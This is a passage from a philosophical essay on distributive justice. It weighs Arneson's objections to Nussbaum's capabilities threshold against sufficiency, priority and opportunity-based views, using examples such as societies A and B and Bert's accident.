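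People might also have options that are adequate one at a time but impossible to combine. For example, a hospital cleaner in A who works early mornings and late evenings might have enough time to keep up her friendships or to play in a band, but not both. Suppose we score lives only on affiliation and play, in that order, and she can choose between a life that scores (6, 1) and one that scores (1, 6).

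Whether she has enough depends on how we apply the threshold of 5. If we check her capabilities separately, she has enough, because for each functioning she could choose some life in which she reaches at least 5. One life gives her 6 for affiliation, and another gives her 6 for play. If we check them together, she does not have enough, because no single life open to her reaches the threshold for every functioning.

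Sen's formal definition of capability favours the joint check, because he defines a person's capability as a set of whole lives. Axelsen and Nielsen make a related point in *Capabilitarian sufficiency*. They defend the idea that justice is fulfilled when everyone has enough, and think it is most plausible when its defenders pay attention to how the central capabilities are connected in practice. Nussbaum could adopt the joint check without taking a view on which lives are best, and then say that the cleaner lacks enough capability and that her employer's shifts are part of the reason. So if lives in A go badly in this way, they are not a counterexample to Nussbaum's theory, because it was a mistake to give the cleaner a 6 for both capabilities.

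Tastes formed around trivial pursuits are harder for Nussbaum to deal with. Consider a man in A with a decent wage, a good education and friends who would be glad to see him. He spends nearly all his free time playing slot-machine games on his phone. He started because everyone around him played them and the companies that make them advertise heavily. He knows he could stop at any time, but he is content.

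Nussbaum's criticism of preferences that people have formed by adjusting to poor options does not apply to him, because his options were never poor. He has 6 for every capability, and so did his neighbours when he was growing up. A broader account of adaptive preferences might cover him, but Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum’s Adaptive Preferences*, observes that Nussbaum never gives a clear account of them, even though they are an important part of the motivation for her theory. If Nussbaum extended the idea to tastes formed under advertising and fashion, she would have to explain what is wrong with those tastes, since advertising and fashion also get people to take up running and the piano. The obvious difference is that running and the piano are better uses of a person's time, but a political liberal cannot let the state rely on that judgment.

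Some people with tastes like his do lack a capability. A gambler who wants to stop but cannot has too little control over his life for us to give him a 6 for practical reason. Nussbaum can object to his situation by pointing to something he cannot do. The man with the phone has no such inability, so Arneson's objection rests mainly on people like him and on people who don't take good options even though nothing prevents them.

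### A partial theory of justice

Nussbaum can reply that she never said A was just. She offers her list as only a partial account of justice, so a society that secures everything on it may still fail a fuller account. In *The Capabilities Approach and Ethical Cosmopolitanism*, a response to the legal scholar Noah Feldman, she presents the ten capabilities as what any "minimally just society" will secure. Even a critic such as Johnson (2014), in *Political Liberal or Comprehensive Capabilities?*, describes her theory as partial.

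The reply succeeds against one version of the objection. Arneson reads Nussbaum as holding that justice requires everyone to have enough, and he takes this sufficiency principle to mean that egalitarians should attend almost exclusively to people below the threshold. But as Axelsen and Nielsen explain, sufficiency views combine a positive thesis, that bringing people above some threshold is especially important, with a negative thesis, which limits what justice demands once people are above it. Nussbaum clearly accepts the positive thesis. If her theory is partial, she need not accept the negative one, and then premises 1 to 4 do not show that she has said anything false.

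By replying this way, she concedes that her theory contains no reason of justice to prefer B. Whether that matters depends on what she could add to the theory. A limit on inequality above the threshold would make no difference to A, where everyone is equal. She could add that the state should help people to live better lives once they have enough capability. This would give her a reason to prefer B, but her political liberalism excludes reasons of this kind. A government acting on this reason would have to tell its citizens that it was changing the schools because some ways of living are better than others.

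Nussbaum's theory is therefore less open-ended than the word "partial" suggests. She leaves open what else justice requires, but she also restricts the reasons on which a state may act, and that restriction still applies once everyone has reached the threshold. A government that followed her in both respects could not prefer B on the ground that people live better there. She can defend the restriction, but only by arguing for neutrality, not by pointing out that her theory is partial.

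The idea of dignity doesn't give Nussbaum grounds to find fault with A, even if a life that scores 20 is undignified. *Nussbaum's political liberalism* describes the threshold as the line below which nobody can live a dignified human life. The threshold marks the point at which a dignified life becomes possible, and everyone in A has passed it. Whether they go on to live well is up to them.

Nussbaum also holds that every nation now falls short of the threshold, as *Nussbaum's political liberalism* records. She might say that governments have plenty to do before they need to choose between A and B. But governments regularly make decisions about people above the threshold while others are still below it. Suppose that one citizen of each society has only 4 for bodily health. Both societies now fail by the same amount. Every other life still scores 20 in A and 70 in B, and the rule still gives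 no reason to prefer B. A country faces Arneson's question even before it achieves minimal justice, whenever it decides what to teach children who will be above the threshold either way.

### Reasons outside justice

A defender of Nussbaum can also grant that B is better but deny that justice is the reason. Nussbaum already separates what she believes about ethics from what she wants the state to enforce. In *The Capabilities Approach and Ethical Cosmopolitanism*, she explains that her own ethical view includes claims about love of family and locality that are not part of her political doctrine. The political doctrine is also compatible with ethical views she rejects, such as an extreme form of Stoic cosmopolitanism. She could likewise think that people in B live far better than people in A and hope that A will change. Parents, friends, churches and newspapers could try to change it.

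This reply accepts premise 1 and rejects premise 2, because there can be reasons to favor B even if A is not unjust. Similarly, a man who pays his debts, keeps his promises and harms nobody, but never does anyone a kindness, has treated nobody unjustly, though it would still be better if he were kind.

The example of A and B is good evidence that there is some reason to prefer B, since everyone in B is better off and nobody has less capability. But it does not show that A is unjust, which also requires the premise that people have an enforceable claim on one another to better lives. With that premise, Arneson's conclusion follows easily. He holds that a benefit has more moral value the larger it is and the worse off the recipient would otherwise be over a lifetime. On his view, raising every life from 20 to 70 without reducing anyone's capability would therefore be one of the most valuable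 things a state could do.

But he would not condemn every society in which lives score 20. His principle requires us to bring about the greatest moral value we can. If an incurable disease kept everyone at 20 and nobody could change that, the society would be unfortunate but not unjust. He thinks A is unjust because its members could have been living as people do in B.

Whether the appeal to reasons outside justice is satisfactory depends on who can act on them. The lives in A and B differ because of schooling, work and public culture. A newspaper can recommend better uses of an evening, but it cannot write the school curriculum or the labour laws. Suppose the education ministry in A must choose one of two curricula that cost the same and bring every pupil to 6 for all ten capabilities. The ministers know from experience that pupils taught the old curriculum go on to lives that score 20,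 and those taught the new one to lives that score 70.

If the ministers may not count the better lives as a reason, they could ask the parents. If most parents want the new curriculum, the ministers can adopt it because citizens asked for it, which is a neutral justification. But these parents grew up in A and may prefer the schooling they know, in which case the same procedure will keep A as it is. Neutral reasons can favour B, but only if circumstances such as the parents' preferences happen to support it, and the fact that children would live much better would not be among those reasons.

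So it matters a great deal what "outside justice" means. If a state may act on reasons that are not reasons of justice, the ministers can choose the new curriculum because it leads to better lives, and Nussbaum and Arneson would agree about what to do. They would still disagree about whether the pupils had a right to it, which would matter if the new curriculum were expensive and other things competed for the money. But Nussbaum could not allow the state to act on such reasons without loosening her commitment to neutrality. If a state may act only on neutral reasons, then she has granted that B is better and barred the institution best able to bring it about from acting for that reason. She would need to show that a state wrongs or endangers its citizens when it acts on judgments about good lives, which may be true but does not follow from the meaning of the word "justice".

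### Would people with real options live like this?

A more practical reply is that A could hardly exist, because people who are healthy, educated and free, with time for friends and recreation, will mostly find good ways to live. The objection would then describe only a theoretical possibility, which a theory meant to guide real constitutions could ignore.

This has some merit, because several of the central capabilities are hard to have without also having the corresponding good. Someone with the capability for a life of normal length will usually live one. A woman who is safe from assault benefits from her safety without having to choose to use it. Other capabilities develop through practice. Few people become able to reason about their lives, or to form attachments, without having done some of it as children. People at level 6 therefore have some good things whatever they choose, and a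 score of 20 for every person at that level may be implausibly low.

But the reply depends on facts that nobody can check. If Nussbaum is right that every nation falls below the threshold, we have not yet seen how people live in a society where everyone has reached it. We could instead study individuals who are well above it today, but an assessment confined to capabilities would not be enough, because we would also need to record what they do.

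Arneson's objection also doesn't require a society in which everyone lives badly. In a country of ten million people who all have 6 for every capability, 9.5 million lives might score 70 while the other 500,000, or one in twenty, score 20. A small change to what the schools teach would have brought those 500,000 lives up to 70 as well. Under the threshold rule, the government has no more reason to make that change than it did in A. If people with real options rarely live badly, the problem is smaller, but we still need to decide what to do about those who do.

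By relying on this reply, Nussbaum would also concede that capabilities matter partly because they usually lead to better lives. Being told that A is unlikely reassures us only if we wanted capabilities to lead to good lives in the first place. Once we accept that, it is hard to see why a government should take no interest in the cases where capabilities do not lead to better lives. Nussbaum could answer that people are entitled to these capabilities simply because of their dignity, however their lives turn out. That answer is consistent, but it applies to A equally well whether A is common or rare.

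## What a threshold ignores above and below the line

Under Nussbaum's rule, a society either passes or fails. A government needs more guidance, because it usually has to choose between policies that would all leave someone below some threshold. To guide that choice, a sufficiency principle must rank outcomes. Arneson objects to these rankings, and also to what a threshold permits once everyone is above it.

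### The positive and negative theses

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known statement of a sufficiency principle in 1987. He held that morality requires each person to have enough, and that if everyone had enough, it would not matter whether some had more than others. In *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007), Paula Casal divided this position into a positive thesis, that reaching the threshold is especially important, and a negative thesis, that principles such as equality and priority are irrelevant above it. Casal concludes, according to Farrelly's *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* (2007), that sufficiency can supplement equality and priority but cannot replace them.

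Few people deny the positive thesis, but the negative thesis is much harder to accept. Frankfurt's principle implies that if everyone in a country has enough, there is nothing wrong with some people being far richer than others only because of the families they were born into.

Most defenders now hold a more moderate view. Knight (2021), in *Enough is too much*, describes it as giving "lexical" priority to getting people enough, or as close to enough as possible. This means defenders can care about equality among people who have enough, but only when nothing more can be done for anyone who has less.

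Knight counts Nussbaum among these defenders because she calls a basic level of capability a necessary condition of justice. That does not quite commit her to their view, because a necessary condition does not settle how much a government should spend on removing a small shortfall. But Nussbaum denies that gains elsewhere can make up for a shortfall in a central capability, so it is hard to see how she could let gains above the line outweigh a shortfall below it.

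### Two cases against the line

One objection to sufficiency principles is that they can rank a small benefit for someone near the line above a large benefit for someone far below it. Knight cites Arneson's later attack on sufficiency for this objection. That essay, subtitled "'Good Enough' Is Not Good Enough", appeared in the 2006 collection *Capabilities Equality*.

Suppose 100 units of lifetime well-being count as enough, and a government can afford only one of three programmes. The first would raise Ana from 99 to 100. The second would raise Ben from 16 to 81. The third would raise each of two million people from 121 to 196.

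If the government tries to maximise the number of people who have enough, as Frankfurt proposed, it must help Ana. Her gain of one unit would take her over the line, while Ben would gain 65 units and remain below it. The two million would gain 75 units each, but they already have enough, so helping them would not increase the number.

A defender can deal with Ben's case by measuring how far people fall short instead of counting how many do. Helping Ana would reduce the total shortfall by 1, and helping Ben would reduce it by 65, so the government should help Ben. Knight agrees that this answers the objection, since providing "as close to enough as is possible" never meant ignoring people who cannot reach the line. Roger Crisp and Robert Huseby go further and give extra weight to those furthest below it. But another defender of sufficiency, Benbaji, denies in *The Doctrine of Sufficiency*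 that the worse off of two people below the line must always have some priority.

The repair does not help the two million. Raising them from 121 to 196 removes no shortfall, so Ana's programme still takes priority, even if she would gain only a tenth of a unit and however many people were in the larger group. Knight calls this kind of objection "excessiveness", because the principle demands too much for people below the line, whereas Casal had complained that it demands too little for those above it. He thinks Arneson and other critics did not distinguish the two complaints. The distinction matters because a defender who drops the negative thesis avoids Casal's complaint but still has to help Ana before the two million.

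### How a priority principle ranks the same cases

Arneson's own view is a priority principle, with extra weight for the worse off and no cut-off. In its simplest form, the principle tells us to maximise

V = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ),

where wᵢ is the lifetime well-being of person i. The function g always rises as well-being rises, but it is concave, which means that it rises more slowly at higher levels. A unit of well-being therefore adds something to V whoever receives it, and adds more if the recipient has less. Arneson also gives more weight to benefits for people who are more deserving, which this formula leaves out.

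The square root is a convenient example of a concave function. Raising Ana adds √100 − √99, or about 0.05. Raising Ben adds √81 − √16, which is 5. Raising each of the two million adds √196 − √121, which is 3, even though each gains more well-being than Ben.

| Programme | People brought to the line | Shortfall removed | Increase in V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, 99 to 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Ben, 16 to 81 | 0 | 65 | 5 |
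| Two million people, 121 to 196 | 0 | 0 | 6,000,000 |

Any concave function would favour Ben over Ana, because he gains more units, all of them at a lower level. The comparison between Ben and people above the line depends on which function we choose. With the square root, two people rising from 121 to 196 are enough to outweigh him. With g(w) = −1/w, which favours the badly off more strongly, it takes sixteen. Arneson's principle does not specify which function is right, and someone may reasonably feel that two is too few.

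A more serious complaint from defenders of sufficiency is that a priority principle lets trivial pleasures outweigh suffering if enough people enjoy them. Suppose some people have 400 units each, and a chocolate would give each of them a tenth of a unit. On the square-root version, giving 2,001 of them a chocolate would be better than raising Ben from 16 to 81. According to *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum* (2024), Crisp and Benbaji find such results unreasonable and conclude that small benefits to the well off should have no weight against relieving the badly off.

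The paper replies that a single example is misleading, because trivial losses add up. If a government takes a tenth of a unit from each well-off person to help Ben, someone else will soon need the same help, since rare diseases and accidents keep pushing people below the line. After 3,000 such decisions, each person who started with 400 units has 100. A rule that gives their losses no weight in any one decision permits the whole fall, so the threshold becomes the most that anyone can have, though it was meant to be a minimum.

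This is a good reason to give gains above the line some weight, but it doesn't determine how much. Someone who accepts it could still think that 2,001 chocolates are far too few to outweigh what Ben would gain.

### Where to put the line

How bad these results are depends on how high the threshold is. *Capabilitarian sufficiency* borrows a dilemma from Casal. If the threshold is low, say at basic needs, we can easily see why everyone must reach it, but not why inequality between people who have barely enough and the super-rich should be irrelevant. If it is high, say at the point where people are content with what they have, inequalities above it are easier to ignore, but it is hard to believe that justice urgently requires everyone to be content.

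Arneson's worry about poor lives applies most clearly to a low threshold. *Healthy enough?* (Drydyk 2021) describes Allen Alvarez's proposal that people are healthy enough if they are physically and mentally able to carry out vital tasks such as making a living. Most people would agree that society should bring everyone up to this standard, but a woman could meet it and still be too tired after work to do anything except sleep.

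We also can't find the right level simply by looking for a point where more of something stops helping. Knight imagines that people need 100 pills to be free of severe pain, and that any further pills are merely decorative. Everyone, including people who care only about total well-being, would agree that the hundredth pill matters and the next one does not. The number matters here because of the pain, whereas a threshold that supports a sufficiency principle has to matter in itself, even though people still benefit from having more.

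Nussbaum favours a high threshold. Her *Aspiration and the Capabilities List* (2015) proposes that nations set their own thresholds, partly according to their history and circumstances, but that these should be "strongly aspirational". Her example is India, which made schooling an enforceable constitutional right in 2010 although many of its schools were in miserable condition. The goal was realistic, since Kerala and Tamil Nadu had nearly achieved full elementary enrolment, helped by flexible school hours and a free midday meal that gave poor parents a reason to send their children to school instead of to work. Nussbaum concludes that a threshold should be difficult but not impossible to meet, because people do not know what they can achieve until they try.

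A high line weakens Arneson's objection because fewer lives that go badly will be above it. Kerala and Tamil Nadu show that a state can bring most children up to a demanding standard, but Nussbaum's rule covers every citizen. Some people will fall short of normal health or length of life whatever anyone spends on them, and there is often one more treatment that would help a little. Arneson's entry on equality in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same difficulty for a society that makes equal welfare its first priority. Such a society would have to keep transferring resources to a severely disabled person for even a tiny benefit, however much others lost. If gains above the line can never outweigh a shortfall below it, a higher line gives more people an unlimited claim on resources.

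For some capabilities, it is also unclear what reaching the threshold would mean. Drydyk argues that nobody can say how long an adequately healthy life should last for each person, because people differ and medical knowledge is imperfect. He would instead look for health inequalities between social groups, which show that some people could have lived healthier lives. The standard then depends partly on how healthy the healthiest groups are, so it rises whenever their health improves.

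A high threshold also begins to look like a standard of flourishing. Nussbaum wants education to enable people to take part in political debate and "to enjoy the pursuit of understanding". The second aim would fit easily into a perfectionist's description of a good life. Nobody has to take up these opportunities, but lawmakers must still decide how much understanding, play or friendship people should be able to have. The more they aim to provide, the less they can justify it by saying that people need these things for almost any plan of life.

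### Capabilities that must be equal

Another reply is to keep the threshold but let it depend on what other people have. Nussbaum does this for some capabilities. As Drydyk shows, she holds that people have enough political, religious and civil liberty only if they have as much as everyone else. Suppose some citizens have two votes and the others have one. One vote is enough where nobody has more, but here it marks its holder as inferior.

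Nussbaum suggests that people also lack enough education if their schools are much worse than other people's, but she sees no similar reason to require equal housing. She also says her proposal is compatible with complete equality or with Rawls's difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. For these reasons, Drydyk thinks it is a mistake to classify her as defending the negative thesis. He also thinks the example of voting refutes that thesis.

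The example refutes a version of the negative thesis on which one vote is always enough. But a defender could say that the citizens with one vote do not have enough, precisely because others have two, and that inequality would no longer matter if everyone did have enough. This reply, however, could protect the negative thesis from any counterexample, because whenever an inequality seems unjust, the defender can say that the people with less must be below the threshold. The defender therefore needs an independent way of telling when an inequality leaves somebody without enough. Even then, requiring equality would do nothing for a society like A, where everyone already has the same.

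### Freedom from duress

In *Freedom from Duress* (2015), Axelsen and Nielsen try to supply the missing test. They apply to distributive justice the legal idea of duress, which may excuse a crime committed under a serious threat because almost anyone would have given in to the pressure. They argue that a person has enough when she is free from significant pressure against succeeding in the central areas of human life, such as health, critical thought, social relations and political freedom. An inequality matters if it puts her under that kind of pressure. Her neighbour's better dinner doesn't matter in this way, because her own is no less nourishing for it, but a second vote for her neighbour would reduce her influence on laws she has to obey.

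Axelsen and Nielsen accept both of Casal's theses, and they defend the negative one by limiting what justice covers. They compare two imaginary societies, Succeedia and Squandaria. In Succeedia everyone has enough freedom in each central area. In Squandaria some people lack good health or have never learned to think critically, but they are just as content as people in Succeedia because they have splendid opportunities to count blades of grass, which they enjoy. Axelsen and Nielsen judge Succeedia more just, because people can claim from one another what a successful life requires, and nobody needs to count grass to live successfully.

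The comparison is a good argument against measuring justice by contentment, but a weaker defence of the negative thesis. Some people in Squandaria are below the threshold, so the example does not test what happens above it. Suppose instead that everyone has a 60 per cent chance of forming lasting friendships, and that this counts as having "sufficient probabilities" of success. A cheap change to working hours would raise the chance to 95 per cent. Friendship is still a central area of life, and the people who would end up alone without the change are worse off. But by hypothesis nobody is under significant pressure, so on this view the change is not a matter of justice. We could call a 60 per cent chance a form of duress, but that would raise the threshold again, and we could ask the same question about the step from 95 to 99 per cent.

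Freedom from duress also moves away from neutrality. Axelsen and Nielsen admit that a list of central areas is perfectionist "in a moderate sense", and they think society should promote some valuable forms of life and discourage clearly worthless ones, without coercing anybody. They even hold that the people of Squandaria would have a claim of justice to policies that encouraged them toward parenthood or critical reflection, even if this reduced their opportunities for counting grass. Arneson could agree with much of this. But once a theory lets the state encourage better pursuits among people below the line, its defenders need a reason why the state should stop when people reach it, because a successful life presumably matters just as much to somebody who already has an adequate chance of one.

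### Giving up strict priority

Other defenders keep the positive thesis and drop the negative one. Liam Shields replaces the negative thesis with a "shift thesis", on which our reasons for benefiting people change when they reach the threshold, so that inequalities above it matter much less than shortfalls below. *Why not More Equality?* describes Shields as agnostic about inequalities above the threshold, not indifferent to them. He leaves the question of how much they matter to a fuller theory.

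Knight grants for the sake of argument that some threshold matters morally, but he recommends treating sufficiency as one value to balance against others. He argues that strict priority disregards four things: the size of the benefits at stake, the number of people who could have them, what people are responsible for or deserve, and how advantages above the line are distributed. The example of the two million illustrates the first two. The third would matter if Ana had spent years taking foolish risks with her health and Ben had lost his while rescuing other people.

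A simple version of the softer principle would count each unit below the line ten times as much as a unit above it. Helping Ana would score 10, helping Ben 650, and helping the two million 150 million. This is the same order as under the priority principle, but nine people would have to rise from 121 to 196 to outweigh helping Ben, compared with two under the square root. The softer principle thus avoids the problems in both of Arneson's cases and still protects people below the line more strongly than he might.

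Defenders of the softer view have to explain why the weight changes so suddenly at the threshold. Raising someone from 99 to 100 would count ten times as much as raising her from 100 to 101, although she would hardly notice the difference. Nussbaum has the beginnings of an answer, since she thinks a life worthy of human dignity first becomes possible at the threshold. But she also lets nations set their own levels, and it would be surprising if such an important moral boundary lay at 95 in one country and 110 in its neighbour. Knight accepts that the softer view needs more specification than a priority principle does. Its defenders have to say where the line is and how much it counts, as well as how to weigh benefits on either side of it.

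The softer principle also requires a measure of what people gain above the line. The examples of Ana and Ben gave each life a score, but Nussbaum's rule needs no such score because it compares each capability only with its own threshold. Suppose that everyone has 6 for every capability, that every threshold is 5, and that a government can afford to raise either bodily health or play to 8. Nussbaum's rule does not rank either option above the other. Applying the softer principle means deciding which improvement is larger, which requires weighting the two capabilities against each other.

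A priority principle needs at least as much. Arneson's encyclopedia entry notes that any theory that sometimes asks better-off people to help worse-off people must explain how to tell which are which. To apply V, we must also know how much better off one person is than another. The entry records the usual objection to using welfare for this purpose: citizens of a modern society reasonably disagree about what makes a life good. Thresholds have an advantage here for a political liberal, because officials can often tell whether a child has learned to read without deciding how good her life is.

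Nussbaum could soften her theory and keep much of that advantage by counting additional capabilities above the line, rather than well-being. But she would have no answer to the example of societies A and B, whose members have exactly the same capabilities, though those in B live far better. Her theory would still rank the two societies equally, however much weight she gave to additional capabilities.

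## Whether justice should count opportunities or how lives turn out

A theory that counts only people's opportunities cannot distinguish society A from society B, because the citizens of B have the same opportunities but get more out of them. To find A unjust, we also have to count how people's lives turn out. Capability theorists have reasons for refusing to do that, not all of which depend on neutrality.

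### The case for opportunities

One reason to count opportunities is respect for choice. A government that aimed at healthy functioning would have a reason to stop a boxer from fighting. One that aimed at the capability for health would make sure he could see a doctor, and let him decide whether to box.

Another part is personal responsibility. The philosopher Vallentyne, in *Capabilities vs. Opportunities for Well-being*, imagines two people, Diligent and Indolent, who begin adult life with identical capabilities. Diligent works hard to develop hers, while Indolent unwisely prefers short-term pleasures. After many years, Diligent has much better capabilities. Vallentyne thinks Indolent has no claim to extra resources, though she might have one if justice depended only on where people end up. He relies on Ronald Dworkin's distinction between brute luck, which a person could not reasonably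 have influenced, and option luck, which she could. Being born with a disease is bad brute luck, and an injury from a climbing trip is usually bad option luck. In Vallentyne's view, people have no claim to compensation for bad option luck.

Choosing can also be valuable in itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Sen cites Marx, who wanted individuals to dominate chance and circumstances rather than be dominated by them. Suppose a woman's parents choose a husband for her, and he happens to be the man she would have picked. She may be just as happy with him, but she has missed the value of making the choice herself.

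This does not settle what the opportunities should be for. Dworkin rejected equality of welfare in favour of equality of resources. On Arneson's reading, Dworkin was comparing a guarantee of equal welfare with an equal opportunity for resources, and so changed both the good being equalised and whether people were guaranteed it. A theory can also offer people equal opportunity for welfare, the position Arneson took in 1989.

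To support his present complaint about society A, Arneson therefore has to show that outcomes matter to justice, as well as give an objective account of the good. Suppose everyone in A could have had a life that scored 70 by using their options better. A theory of equal opportunity for objectively good lives would then give us no more reason to criticise A than Nussbaum's rule does.

### What a useless opportunity shows

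His test case is a useless opportunity. He thinks we would have no duty to provide an opportunity if we knew it would do nobody any good.

But an opportunity can do someone good even if she never takes it. A person who is fasting has food that she will certainly not eat. If we took it away, she would eat no less, but she would no longer be fasting, because she would have nothing to refuse. To apply Arneson's test properly, we have to imagine an opportunity that does no good of any kind, including the good of having chosen for oneself. Someone who values choice can agree that we have no duty to provide it.

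A duty can lapse in this way without being a duty to provide a mere means. If a man promises to drive a friend to the airport and the airline cancels her flight, he no longer has to drive her, but it does not follow that promises matter only because of the good that keeping them does. Similarly, people might have a claim to certain opportunities only while those opportunities could be useful to somebody.

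Arneson can reply that having chosen to fast is part of how the woman's life turns out. An outcome theory can count choosing as one of the things that make a life go well, along with friendship and knowledge. This reply removes much of the disagreement, but leaves open how to weigh choice against other goods. If choosing is one good among several, a state may restrict it whenever people gain enough of something else, whereas if people have a claim to choose, the state may not do so, or at least not so easily.

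In practice, governments are never certain that an opportunity is useless. Suppose a clinic would bring 500 units of well-being to anyone who used it, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that one person will. Its expected benefit is half a unit, so even someone who cares only about outcomes has some reason to build it. The two views will therefore recommend many of the same policies.

### Bert's accident

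Arneson gave up equal opportunity for welfare because of a case that Marc Fleurbaey put to him at a conference in Caen in 1996. Suppose a society has given everyone a perfectly fair initial share of opportunities. Bert, a young man, rides his motorcycle at reckless speed in a deserted place where he can hurt only himself. He could have bought accident insurance but did not. He crashes, and he will spend the rest of his life in a vegetative state unless he has an inexpensive operation that would restore normal mental functioning and give him good prospects.

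Arneson thinks justice surely requires the operation. But Bert had his fair share of opportunities and lost it through his own choice, and the money would have to come out of other people's fair shares. Equal opportunity for welfare therefore implies that helping him would be unjust. Arneson grants that more qualified versions might escape this result, but he had no reply in defense of his own version.

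He finds four considerations behind our reaction to the case, and he tests them by changing its details:

1. The operation does a great deal of good at small cost. The case for it weakens as the cost rises or the benefit shrinks.
2. Bert is young and would have a very bad life as a whole without it. We would have less reason to help Grandpa Bert, who has already enjoyed an excellent life.
3. His bad luck is out of proportion to his fault, since he was reckless once. If he had ridden recklessly for years and had many accidents, each of which damaged his brain a little, he would have a weaker claim.
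4. His recklessness served no good purpose. If he had suffered the same injuries by running into a burning building to save people, we would have a further reason to help him.

The simple priority principle explains the first two considerations. If the function g is the square root, a benefit of 19 units adds about 2.6 to V when it raises someone's lifetime well-being from 6 to 25, but only 1 when it raises it from 81 to 100. The other two considerations are about what Bert deserves, which is why Arneson gives extra weight to benefits for the deserving. He does not specify how much weight, so we can use his principle to work out whether each change in the story strengthens or weakens Bert's claim, but not when Bert no longer has one.

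Bert's case is strong evidence against any theory that gives people fair opportunities at the start of adult life and then leaves them to bear the results. It is a much weaker objection to Nussbaum's theory, because her threshold rule makes no exception for people who are at fault. After the crash, Bert cannot reason, move about or form attachments, so he is below nearly every threshold and has a claim to the operation however he came to need it.

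The problem is that the rule gives Bert the same claim whether he is young Bert or Grandpa Bert, has had one accident or twenty, and needs a cheap operation or a ruinously expensive one. Nussbaum lets governments set priorities when they cannot do everything at once, and they could use Arneson's four considerations to do so. But those considerations would have to come from outside the thresholds, which do not take account of costs, whole lives or desert.

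The case also does not show that justice should count outcomes instead of opportunities, because the operation restores both. To separate them, suppose the doctors know that Bert will recover fully and then spend his days contentedly playing slot-machine games, so that the rest of his life goes much worse than it could. On a capability view, they have as much reason to operate as before, but on Arneson's view they have less, because the operation does Bert less good. Many people would side with the capability theorist and think it insulting for a hospital to ask what patients plan to do with their recovery. Arneson could answer that hospitals should not ask, because they would often guess wrongly and frighten people away. That is a good reason not to ask, but it doesn't explain why the question seems wrong even when the doctors have guessed correctly.

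### Capabilities as opportunities for well-being

Arneson's old view and the capability view may differ less than they seem to. Vallentyne argues that the most plausible capability view is the same as a slightly generalised version of equal opportunity for well-being. He asks only what a theory should distribute, and leaves open whether opportunities should be equal, sufficient or distributed in some other way.

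He first argues that all functionings count, including bad ones such as being in pain. Singing beautifully is not necessary for a good human life, but it can make one much better. Since almost any functioning could affect how well somebody lives, he thinks it arbitrary for a basic principle of justice to leave some out. Governments still need a short list for practical purposes. Even a theory that requires only a threshold should, in his view, compare that threshold with the total value of everything a person can do and be.

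Vallentyne next asks what it takes to have an opportunity. A woman in a coma controls nothing, but she can be well nourished if the people around her are disposed to feed her through a drip. Vallentyne follows Sen in calling this "effective freedom" and in holding that justice should count it. He even counts opportunities that depend on favours. If two disabled people cannot leave home without help that nobody is obliged to give, and only one has willing neighbours, he thinks justice should take the difference into account. He excludes whatever results from option luck, so Indolent has no claim on Diligent.

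With these choices made, the two views nearly coincide. Functionings cover everything a person does or is, so an opportunity for a good life is an opportunity for some combination of functionings. Vallentyne removes the two remaining differences by broadening the well-being view. He includes opportunities for things people have reason to value besides their own well-being, such as the health of the environment, and he allows freedom to have some value beyond its results. He calls this broader version the "value of opportunity" view.

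Vallentyne shows that equal opportunity for well-being and the capability view need not disagree about whether a gain in one functioning can make up for a loss in another. Suppose that one of two people has multiple sclerosis and that no amount of money compensates for it. Equal opportunity for well-being then requires curing the disease if possible, and otherwise giving the sick person all the money, although the healthy person will still be better off. A capability view requires the same.

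The argument succeeds for anyone who already thinks that justice is about opportunities for a good life. Nussbaum instead asks what people need for a life worthy of human dignity, and she wants an answer that citizens can accept without agreeing about which lives are best. She therefore has a reason to leave singing off her list, even though it enriches many lives. Vallentyne concludes that the main task is to find the right theory of value for functionings, but Nussbaum adopted separate thresholds partly so that the state would not have to find one.

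Vallentyne's version also has the fault that made Arneson abandon the original. Bert's accident was option luck, so on this view he has no claim to the operation. Vallentyne admits that excluding option luck is controversial and much harder to defend than his other steps. He assumes it anyway because he thinks it is widely accepted and that other philosophers, including Dworkin and Arneson in 1989, have defended it well.

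He leaves open how to value a set of opportunities, and the answer affects how societies A and B compare. We could use the average of the possible results, weighted by how likely each is, or the worst result, or some other measure. If we weight the results by how people actually choose, opportunities are worth about 20 in A and about 70 in B, so the two societies are no longer equal. If we assume that everyone chooses reasonably, opportunities in the two societies are worth the same. So an opportunity theorist can find fault with A, but only by using a measure that is close to a forecast of outcomes. That measure would also lower the value of Indolent's opportunities because she is likely to waste them, which the appeal to responsibility was supposed to prevent.

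### Could everyone be worse off?

The economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow raises a different objection to distributing anything except well-being. In *Primary Goods, Capabilities, . . . Or Well-Being?* (2007), he argues that if a theory distributes several means to a good life, departing from the distribution it requires can generally raise everyone's well-being.

An invented example shows how this can happen under a threshold rule. Ruth and Omar each hold 5 units of each of two goods, and the threshold for each good is 5. Ruth cares only about the first good and Omar only about the second. If Ruth trades 3 units of the second good for 3 of Omar's first, each will have 8 units of the good they value but only 2 of the other. Both are better off by their own standards, but a society that satisfied the rule now violates it. To comply again, the government would have to reverse a trade that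 both of them wanted.

The result does not depend on these numbers. It arises whenever a theory ranks one outcome below another because of how means are distributed, even though each person is equally well off in both. If everyone in the lower-ranked outcome then receives a benefit too small to change the ranking, they are all better off there than in the higher-ranked one. Kaplow (2008), in *The Theory of Taxation and Public Economics*, therefore treats the problem with capabilities as one instance of a general danger in giving weight to anything besides well-being.

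Kaplow thinks the objection should also trouble people who care about freedom, autonomy or consent. He has a point against capability theorists in particular, since they prefer opportunities to outcomes largely because they want people to decide for themselves, as Ruth and Omar have done.

Economists have found the same tension in rules that reduce inequality. When there is only one good, transferring some of it from a person with more to a person with less is usually an improvement. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Egalitarian* extends this idea to several goods and finds that much of it still holds if everyone has the same preferences. If preferences differ even minimally, versions of this transfer principle for several goods conflict with the Pareto principle, under which a change that makes everyone better off is an improvement. A threshold rule does not require equality, but it has a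 similar problem because it treats goods alike for people who value them differently.

### Should people be able to trade basic capabilities?

Part of Kaplow's objection no longer applies once we distinguish capabilities from holdings. If Ruth and Omar may trade and later trade back, each can still have 5 units of both goods whenever they like. Their capabilities have grown, because each can now choose between that combination and an uneven one they prefer. A threshold rule for capabilities would give no reason to stop the trade.

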